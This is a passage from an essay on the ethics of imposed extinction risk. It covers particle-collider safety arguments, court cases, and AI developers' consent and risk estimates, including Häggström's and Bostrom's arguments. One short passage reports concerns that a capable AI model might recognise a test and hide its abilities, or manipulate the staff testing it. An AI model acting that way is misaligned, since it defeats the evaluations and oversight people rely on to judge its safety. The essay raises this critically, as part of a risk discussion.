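Neither court has ruled on what a state must do about the risk of human extinction. The judgments about Turkey and Russia came 8 to 16 years after the disasters, whereas a claimant worried about extinction would have to persuade judges to act on a probability beforehand. The Strasbourg court would usually require the danger to be "real and immediate". The tip at Ümraniye met that standard because several expert reports agreed about the methane, but a disputed one-in-a-million estimate probably would not.

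Claimants at the European Court of Human Rights can sue only states, so someone complaining about a company has to argue that the government failed to regulate it. They must also usually be under the authority of the state they sue. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court rejected a climate complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries, partly because they were not within those countries' jurisdiction. It would probably reject a complaint from someone in Lagos endangered by a European laboratory for the same reason. Nigeria could invoke the duty to prevent harm across borders, but only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, and generally only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

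People who aren't yet born have no claim of their own in Strasbourg either. In the Swiss case, the court said that states' legal obligations under the convention extend to people now alive, although it recognised that later generations will bear more of the burden. A judge who followed this reasoning would, like a contractualist, find it hard to count the loss of the human future against a state that risked it.

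## Particle colliders and the comparison with cosmic rays

Physicists who build particle colliders have had to argue in public, and in unusual detail, that an experiment won't end the world. A collider speeds up particles to almost the speed of light, then crashes them into each other. Two machines caused most of the worry. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, began colliding protons in 2009. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories had agreed to either experiment, so any risk of extinction was imposed.

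### Three feared disasters

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how RHIC strips the electrons from gold atoms and sends the bare nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring. The aim is to recreate the state of the universe just after the Big Bang. In 1999, a letter to *Scientific American* raised the fear that the machine might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, his attempt to reassure people seems to have started a different scare, because Wilczek also mentioned strangelets.

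Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, "up" and "down". A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many "strange" quarks. Nobody has found one. If strangelets were more stable than ordinary nuclei and had a negative charge, one could attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, grow and repeat the process. At worst, the Earth would become a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would surround it as they do an ordinary nucleus.

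Another fear was vacuum decay. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is like very pure water, which can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might tip space into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path without warning.

Brookhaven asked four physicists to assess these dangers. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole. They thought a strangelet disaster would need four unlikely things to be true: that strange matter is stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough to matter, that they are negatively charged, and that a collision can make one. The last has been compared to making an ice cube in a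 furnace, because the collisions are so hot.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and the most energetic of them carry far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. The cosmic-ray argument infers from this that colliders are safe:

1. If collisions in a collider can start a disaster, similar natural collisions can start one too.
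2. Nature has produced some very large number of similar collisions, *N*.
3. A disaster would have had effects that we could observe, and we observe none.
4. So the chance that one collision starts a disaster is probably no more than about 1 in *N*.
5. A collider that produces *n* collisions therefore creates a risk of at most about *n*/*N*.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied the cosmic-ray argument to vacuum decay in 1983. Jaffe and colleagues later updated it. They estimated that about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei have happened at RHIC's energy in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a risk of at most 2 × 10^-36. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and counting only gold raises the limit to 2 × 10^-26.

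The argument is harder to make for strangelets, because nobody knows which collisions would produce them. Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. They divided the number of lunar collisions by a million to allow for strangelets that would break up before they stopped moving. They then calculated the risk over RHIC's ten-year life under four assumptions.

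| Collisions assumed to be similar enough to RHIC's | Number on the Moon, after allowing for break-up | Highest risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10^22 | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10^17 | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 | No useful limit |

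The physicists took the lowest figure most seriously because they thought that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was nearly as suitable as gold. But the Moon's survival provides less reassurance as the comparison is restricted to collisions more like those at RHIC.

Collisions on the Moon also differ from those in a collider in how fast their products move. When two cars of equal weight and speed crash head-on, the wreckage stays roughly where it is, but when a speeding car hits a parked one, the wreckage carries on down the road. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly, survive and settle in the surrounding material. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, so a strangelet made there would fly off at close to the speed of light and almost certainly smash against other nuclei. The Moon could therefore survive even if RHIC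 were dangerous.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Such collisions are rare, but space is vast enough for many to occur. Any slow strangelets they produced would drift until a new star formed from the surrounding gas. The strangelets would then consume the star, causing an explosion that would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of RHIC making a dangerous strangelet was at most 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

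Even this argument has a gap. A strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second would have time to come to rest and start growing at RHIC, but in space it would decay millions of years before a star could form. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They relied mainly on theory, and pointed out that devising a scenario the astronomical evidence can't rule out doesn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent examined such gaps and agreed that they don't weaken the theoretical arguments.

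### A bound that allows 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their result "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent multiplied it by the number of people then alive:

2/100,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

With a world population of six billion, Jaffe and colleagues' limit of 1 in 100,000 allows 60,000 expected deaths. If losing everyone is at least as bad as losing the same number of people one at a time, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would accept at most about ten certain deaths for the experiment. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who rejects that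 calculation needs another way to take account of how many people would die.

The figure of 120 comes from a bound that Dar and colleagues calculated, so it is not a forecast. A bound is the highest probability that the evidence leaves open, not an estimate of how likely something is. If doctors give a new drug to 100 patients and nobody dies, they can be about 95% confident that it kills fewer than 3% of patients, but the drug may be harmless. Kent emphasised that the true risk from RHIC might be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. He argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were as high as the bound.

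The bounds were also less strict than they looked. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained that the lunar figures assume cosmic rays would have produced, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its whole history. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival would not be surprising even if the risk from RHIC were as high as the stated bounds. Each bound would have to be about three times higher to give 95% confidence that the risk is below it.

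Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in a billion a year, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report contained a similar error, describing a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the report was revised to remove such phrases and to state that it did not try to decide what limit was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation on the basis of the revised report.

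Kent also asked how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste required the operator of a waste site to keep reducing the risk until the chance of an accident that might typically kill about five people was below 1 in a million a year. To keep expected deaths as low when six billion lives are at stake, the risk of catastrophe would have to be below about 10^-15 a year. If Earth would otherwise have ten billion people at any time for another billion years, each living for a century, extinction would also prevent 10^17 future lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to about 10^-22 a year.

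These limits may be too strict. Research has benefits, and a small chance of a discovery that saves millions of lives could outweigh an even smaller chance of disaster. Kent accepted part of this objection, but replied that it is an argument for taking a risk, whereas the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible. He also thought that further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have made the bounds much tighter before RHIC ran at full power.

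### Black holes and dense stars

By the time CERN was finishing the LHC, the fear of black holes had returned. Some theorists had proposed that space has extra dimensions too small to notice. If so, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), also by Johnson, criticises the way the safety case kept changing. In 1999 physicists had argued that colliders couldn't make black holes. A CERN report in 2003 argued instead that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nearly all physicists expect but nobody has directly observed. New theories call for new safety arguments, but the change is a reason to be wary when experts call an argument conclusive.

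CERN then asked five physicists, four of them from its own staff, for a new review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, counted how often nature had already done what the LHC would do over its planned lifetime:

- Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have repeated the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times.
- Cosmic rays hitting the Sun have repeated it about a billion times.
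- Across the visible universe, nature repeats it more than ten trillion times every second.

These numbers are very reassuring about vacuum decay, which would reach us wherever it began, provided it began long enough ago. They are less decisive for black holes, because any black hole made by a cosmic ray would enter the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while a few of those made by the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap them.

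Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore assumed the worst case, in which Hawking radiation doesn't happen and the black holes last. Electrical forces would slow a charged black hole until it stopped inside the Earth or, if it was too heavy for that, inside the Sun. Both are still here after billions of years. But a neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. It might hit about one particle on its way through the Earth, and it would pass through the Sun as well, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun doesn't rule out a danger from neutral black holes.

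White dwarfs and neutron stars can fill this gap. A white dwarf is the core of a dead star, with roughly the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser still. Giddings and Mangano calculated that such stars would stop even neutral black holes. The rest of their argument depends on how far the strong, extra-dimensional form of gravity reaches:

- If it reaches less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
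- If it reaches more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers have found many that are over a billion years old.

The ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at any distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star, so where their assumptions are wrong, the real case should mostly be safer than the one they analyzed.

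The safety case for the LHC is much stronger than the one for RHIC in 1999. Black holes made at the LHC would be dangerous only if gravity were unexpectedly strong, Hawking radiation failed, the black holes lost their charge by some process that still worked without Hawking radiation, and the astronomical argument were wrong. For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues also used measurements from RHIC, where particles emerged in the proportions expected at a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees. They concluded that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. Experiments at the LHC have since looked for microscopic black holes and found none.

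### Evidence from our own survival

The earlier safety reports did not account for the fact that nobody would be here to notice if vacuum decay had destroyed our part of the universe. The same objection applies to the survival bound on natural extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's long history is compatible with vacuum decay every 10,000 years in an average region of space, if we have been extremely lucky.

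For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom could check objects whose destruction we would have lived to see, such as other planets and very old stars. For vacuum decay, they used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, few regions of space would have survived that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. With an average of 1.1 billion years between disasters, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet as young as ours. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. They took natural collisions to be at least a thousand times more likely than colliders to cause one, which puts the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year.

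Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument contains a basic error. If a disaster can destroy a planet only after it has formed, a planet that formed late is as likely to last the Earth's 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the formation date is no evidence about the risk. This is right about strangelets and black holes. But vacuum decay would also have destroyed regions where planets had yet to form, so the original argument seems to hold there, in the one case where it is needed.

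Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand, because the Brookhaven report supports a factor of only ten on the most cautious assumptions. The bound would then be 1 in 10 billion a year, which allows 0.6 expected deaths a year among six billion people.

### The chance of a mistake in the argument

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction. For Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, this illustrated a general problem with very small probabilities. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The public needs to know the probability of disaster overall:

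P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same problem was central to the dispute over Fouchier's bird-flu laboratory.

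Mistakes happen even when experts know that lives depend on their work. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument about supernovae. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, over 100,000 times the probability bound the argument was supposed to support.

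They then worked backwards from the level of risk people might accept from the LHC. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low.

Physicists can answer that a flawed safety argument doesn't make a machine dangerous. If an engineer finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge, the bridge usually still stands. A strangelet disaster would still require all four unlikely conditions to hold. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument is 1 in 100 million, far below 0.15%. But the independence assumption is weak, because a single misunderstanding about quarks could make several of the conditions true at once.

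The method therefore gives good reason not to take a figure such as 2 × 10^-36 literally, but it doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. Ord and colleagues recommended combining separate arguments, so that a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others, and praised Giddings and Mangano for doing this.

### Evidence of safety or permission to add risk

The cosmic-ray argument uses natural collisions as evidence of how dangerous a collider is, because they resemble the collisions inside it. People also appeal to nature to justify a risk, arguing that a laboratory may add it because nature already exposes everyone to a larger one. The frequency of asteroid strikes can't show whether RHIC is dangerous, because an asteroid strike doesn't resemble a collision between gold nuclei.

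The asteroid test is an argument of this second kind. It treats an artificial extinction risk as acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. A stricter version requires it to be very much smaller. Kent reports that several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible justification for the RHIC bounds. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in a billion a year would narrowly fail the test if the asteroid risk is about 1 in a billion a year, Kent's lower figure, but would pass if it is 1 in 100 million, the higher figure.

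The test has some appeal because people have never worried much about asteroids, so it may seem inconsistent to panic about something less likely. Adding a risk well below the natural one also barely changes anyone's chance of survival. Kent found that many thoughtful people accepted some version of the test, and he didn't claim to have refuted it.

He replies that natural dangers don't normally excuse people who add to them. Everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years, even with no artificial risks. Suppose an industry killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the danger. In a population of six billion, each person's yearly risk would be less than 1 in 500,000, far smaller than their risk of dying from natural causes. Few people would accept the excuse that these deaths were few compared with all the others.

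The comparison also assumes that we must put up with asteroids, but governments can look for them and try to deflect them. The test has no obvious way to deal with several risks at once. If fifty laboratories each created a risk just below the limit, each would pass, but together they would be nearly fifty times as dangerous as the asteroids. Like other examples of Hansson's sheer size fallacy, the test also leaves out whether a safer experiment would serve the same purpose.

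### Compton's three in a million

Atomic bomb tests raised the question of an acceptable extinction risk before colliders did. Before the first test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said that he would have called off the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths.

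It isn't clear where the number came from. Kent found that the Los Alamos report on the subject gives physical reasons why the air wouldn't ignite, but no probability and no way to calculate one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had taken part in the work. Bethe, replying through a colleague, suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton never seems to have corrected Buck's account, so Kent inferred that Compton gave the figure and regarded such a risk as roughly the most that was acceptable. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the test was, but some evidence of how much risk one official would have accepted on everyone's behalf to win a war.

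### The lawsuits

Walter Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter to *Scientific American*, failed to stop RHIC in court. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case that September, ruling that the law requiring environmental reviews of major federal projects didn't apply because American agencies had paid less than a tenth of the LHC's cost and did not control it. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm doesn't entitle someone to sue and that the American government could not have stopped the LHC anyway.

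European courts were no more receptive. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to order an emergency halt. In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a German woman living in Zurich who wanted her government to intervene at CERN. The court held that she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen, and that pointing to the size of the possible harm or expressing a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.

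Without a requirement like this, anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a catastrophe. But the requirement puts the burden of proof on the people exposed to the risk, who know much less about the experiment than the laboratory does. None of these courts decided whether the LHC was safe. Johnson has argued that judges could review such cases without settling the physics, by asking whether the theory behind the safety argument is well established, whether anyone has checked the work carefully, and whether the people who did the work have a stake in the result.

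### Without a natural experiment

Neither the survival bound nor Tegmark and Bostrom's bound covers disasters that only human technology makes possible. For these, there may be no similar natural events from which to calculate *n*/*N*, and no old star or planet whose survival would be evidence of safety. AI has the same problem. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the evolution of human intelligence, which happened once. Several other human species died out as ours spread.

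The rest is mostly expert judgement. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that relying on judgement is normal for new risks and is no excuse for ignoring them. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price adds that the probabilities people have suggested for a disaster caused by AI are "very far from tiny".

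The estimated risk from colliders is so small that allowing for error could only raise it. An estimate of 10% could be too high or too low, and there is nothing like a white dwarf to check it against. Comparing it with the risk from asteroids, though possible, would not show whether it is right.

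## AI developers, consent and the risks people already face

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems resemble the owners of the factory without a filter in many ways. They create a risk that wouldn't otherwise exist, and they could avoid imposing it by not building systems more capable than people. Most of the eight billion people they expose have not agreed to the risk, and many have never used an AI product. If all goes well, much of the money will go to the companies' shareholders and staff, while everyone on Earth shares the danger. The factory's neighbours know whom to sue, but nobody could sue over human extinction because no people or courts would be left.

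AI developers impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, even though the developers would die in the disaster too, just as a drunk driver endangers pedestrians as well as himself. The factory's owners could fit a filter, but AI developers have no equivalent fix, because nobody yet knows how to make a system far more capable than people reliably safe. The only sure way to avoid the risk is to give up or postpone the benefits of such a system.

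### Rivals, governments and users

A developer may say that if it stopped, its rivals would build the same thing. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) thinks this is one reason why companies carry on although their leaders know the risk. Another is that each company believes the world will be safer if it builds the technology first. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then helped to produce Anthropic and xAI. So the belief that a dangerous technology needs a responsible developer has increased the number of developers.

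The excuse has some merit. Suppose closing one company would cut the chance of extinction only from 10% to 9.5%. If that company is more careful than its rivals, closing it might instead raise the risk. But half a percentage point is 40 million expected deaths, and a court rejected Switzerland's similar argument that its share of greenhouse gas emissions was small.

Governments have allowed this work, and some encourage it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to beat China. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could start a war or end with people losing control of AI,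 and they see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Americans elected the Trump administration, so the companies have more legitimacy than they would if they were breaking the law. But AI was a minor issue in the 2024 election, and people in other countries had no vote in it.

Users choose AI products, so they seem more like smokers than like the factory's neighbours, but using a chatbot doesn't show that they accept the risk of extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email accepts, at most, the risks of that chatbot. Giving it up wouldn't protect them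 from a more powerful system that somebody else builds. Their subscription may help to pay for that system, which gives them some involvement, but any consent this implies doesn't extend to other people, just as a smoker's consent doesn't cover the person at the next table.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

Anyone seeking the public's informed consent would have to say how large the risk is, but the people who know most about AI disagree widely about its size. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares the answers of 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey with those of 241 language models that he questioned in November 2026. The table adds Häggström's own judgement, a figure he attributes to Dario Amodei, and another that SmarterArticles attributes to a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies.

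| Who gave the estimate | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 10–25% |
| Olle Häggström | 2025 | Extinction | Well into double digits |
| A company safety researcher | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% |
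| 241 language models | November 2026 | Same as for the AI researchers | Median 10% |

These people were not all answering the same question. The researchers' 5% includes permanent disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive, so multiplying that figure by the world's population would overstate the expected deaths. Only the safety researcher gave a deadline. People who work on AI safety may have chosen the job because they were already worried. Company leaders have motives both to play down the danger and to make their products sound powerful.

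The researchers' answers varied widely around their average, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The language models' answers were much closer together, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they aren't independent confirmation. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat an average of what people have written.

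Many of the people creating the risk, or studying it closely, consider it far larger than anything regulators would allow from a reactor. Their estimates don't prove that the risk is really 5% or 10%. But in May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI, so they can hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen it.

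### A taxi at an opening bridge

Häggström asks his readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, since the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström, writing in August 2025, compares the driver to Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. The chance of disaster at the bridge is known, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. Four lives are at stake in the taxi and eight billion in the release of GPT-5. The driver also asks for permission, while Altman has asked hardly anyone. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver does.

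OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show the release was justified, just as a safe landing wouldn't show that the taxi driver was right to jump. The comparison is weaker on benefits, because the jump saves only five minutes, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might cure cancer. Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the possible harm exceeds that good by many orders of magnitude. His view is plausible for one more version of a chatbot, but much more open to dispute for a system that could end most disease.

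### The Faust parameter

Few people would insist on zero risk. Häggström points out that even crossing the street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, and he wouldn't object to a model with a 1 in 10^30 chance of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't rule out such a risk on that ground alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

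In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. According to Häggström, Aaronson put his own at 2%. Aaronson reasoned that advanced AI might save people from the many other things that threaten humanity. Häggström says only that his own figure is far above 1 in 10^30 and far below the present risk.

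A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's reason could still justify taking that chance if AI removed a larger danger. He and his critics could try to settle whether it does, since that is a factual question, but the answer wouldn't determine whether one person's Faust parameter should bind anyone else. If the danger were only to Aaronson, he would be entitled to accept 2%, just as a climber may take on a dangerous mountain. But his neighbour might accept no more than one in a million, and they can't both have their way.

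Häggström also warns against applying the limit to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 such releases is:

0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

Extinction would then be slightly more likely than survival. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700. The asteroid test has the same fault. In practice the risks wouldn't be fully independent. If one safety method works for all the models, or fails for all of them, each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too. That evidence is weaker if the next model is much more capable.

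Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their current tests can't show this. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Staff also have to run the model inside the company to test it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could manipulate them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was probably not yet able to spread and gather resources by itself, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere likewise called further work "highly desirable" at the end of their report.

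### From medical consent to democratic consent

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström thinks this rule fits AI developers badly. The nearest precedent he finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect almost everyone. Giving everyone a veto would block any such project, and Hansson has argued that anything less shouldn't be called informed consent.

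Häggström still argues that AI companies owe the public a democratic decision. He thinks they would owe it even if there were no danger of extinction, because their plans would transform work and the rest of society. A legitimate decision, he argues, would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw neither condition met in 2025.

This standard is reasonable but hard to meet, because voters rarely understand any technical subject well and no electorate covers the whole world.

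### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Critics of AI companies often compare them to someone playing Russian roulette with humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) prefers to compare developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient has perhaps months to live, and the operation might be fatal, but if it succeeds it will add many healthy years. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the same position, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes. Superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing.

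His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

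(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be much lower:

*x* < 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%

It rises again to 67% if those 60 years are also twice as good as life is now.

Because a patient can also wait for a better surgeon, Bostrom adds a version in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level every year, life expectancy is highest when the launch comes after about nine years. The launch would then still have a 32% chance of killing everyone. Another year's delay would lower that by about 1.6 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would otherwise have had a very long life. If the risk starts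 at 20% and falls at the same rate, life expectancy is highest with an immediate launch.

More elaborate versions usually favour somewhat longer waits, for example when people care less about years in the distant future. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before putting it to full use.

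### What the 97% means

Bostrom limits the claim to the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. This matters because he had shown in a 2003 article that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also lists many ways an attempt to pause AI could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

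The simple model also treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, though the model treats this as a fair bet. He allows for such caution in later versions, where an immediate launch is best in fewer cases, but still in some.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that *x* can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die, which raises another difficulty. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would think this made it right to switch the machine on, even though it is better in one respect than a 97% chance of extinction, because some people would survive to rebuild. The 97% figure is therefore best understood as the risk at which life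 expectancy stops rising. It leaves open whether anyone may take that risk with other people's lives.

### Ordinary deaths, not asteroids

Asteroids have almost no effect on Bostrom's result. On Ord's estimate, they account for 8,000 expected deaths a century, and disease, ageing and accidents kill that many people in about 70 minutes. If astronomers could eliminate the danger from asteroids, the break-even risk would still be 97%.

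A cure for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would make a far bigger difference. If people could already expect another 1,000 years, the break-even risk would fall to 29% (1 − 1,000/1,400). Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much later launch, and that less powerful AI might help to produce it. The case for launching early is therefore much weaker if medicine can make great progress without superintelligence, because people would then have a safer option.

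Bostrom's argument is stronger than the asteroid test because he doesn't excuse one danger by pointing to a larger one. He argues that superintelligence could postpone natural deaths, so Kent's objection that such deaths don't excuse people who add to them doesn't apply. Superintelligence, as Bostrom describes it, is more like Ritov and Baron's imaginary flu vaccine than the factory's fumes.

Participants in the vaccine experiment knew how many children the flu and the vaccine would each kill, but the risk from superintelligence is disputed, and its predicted benefit depends on medicine that doesn't exist. A regulator wouldn't approve a vaccine on that basis, however bad the disease was.

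### A patient who never agreed

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against the patient's will commits a serious wrong, even if the operation is in the patient's interest and succeeds. In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He wants a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

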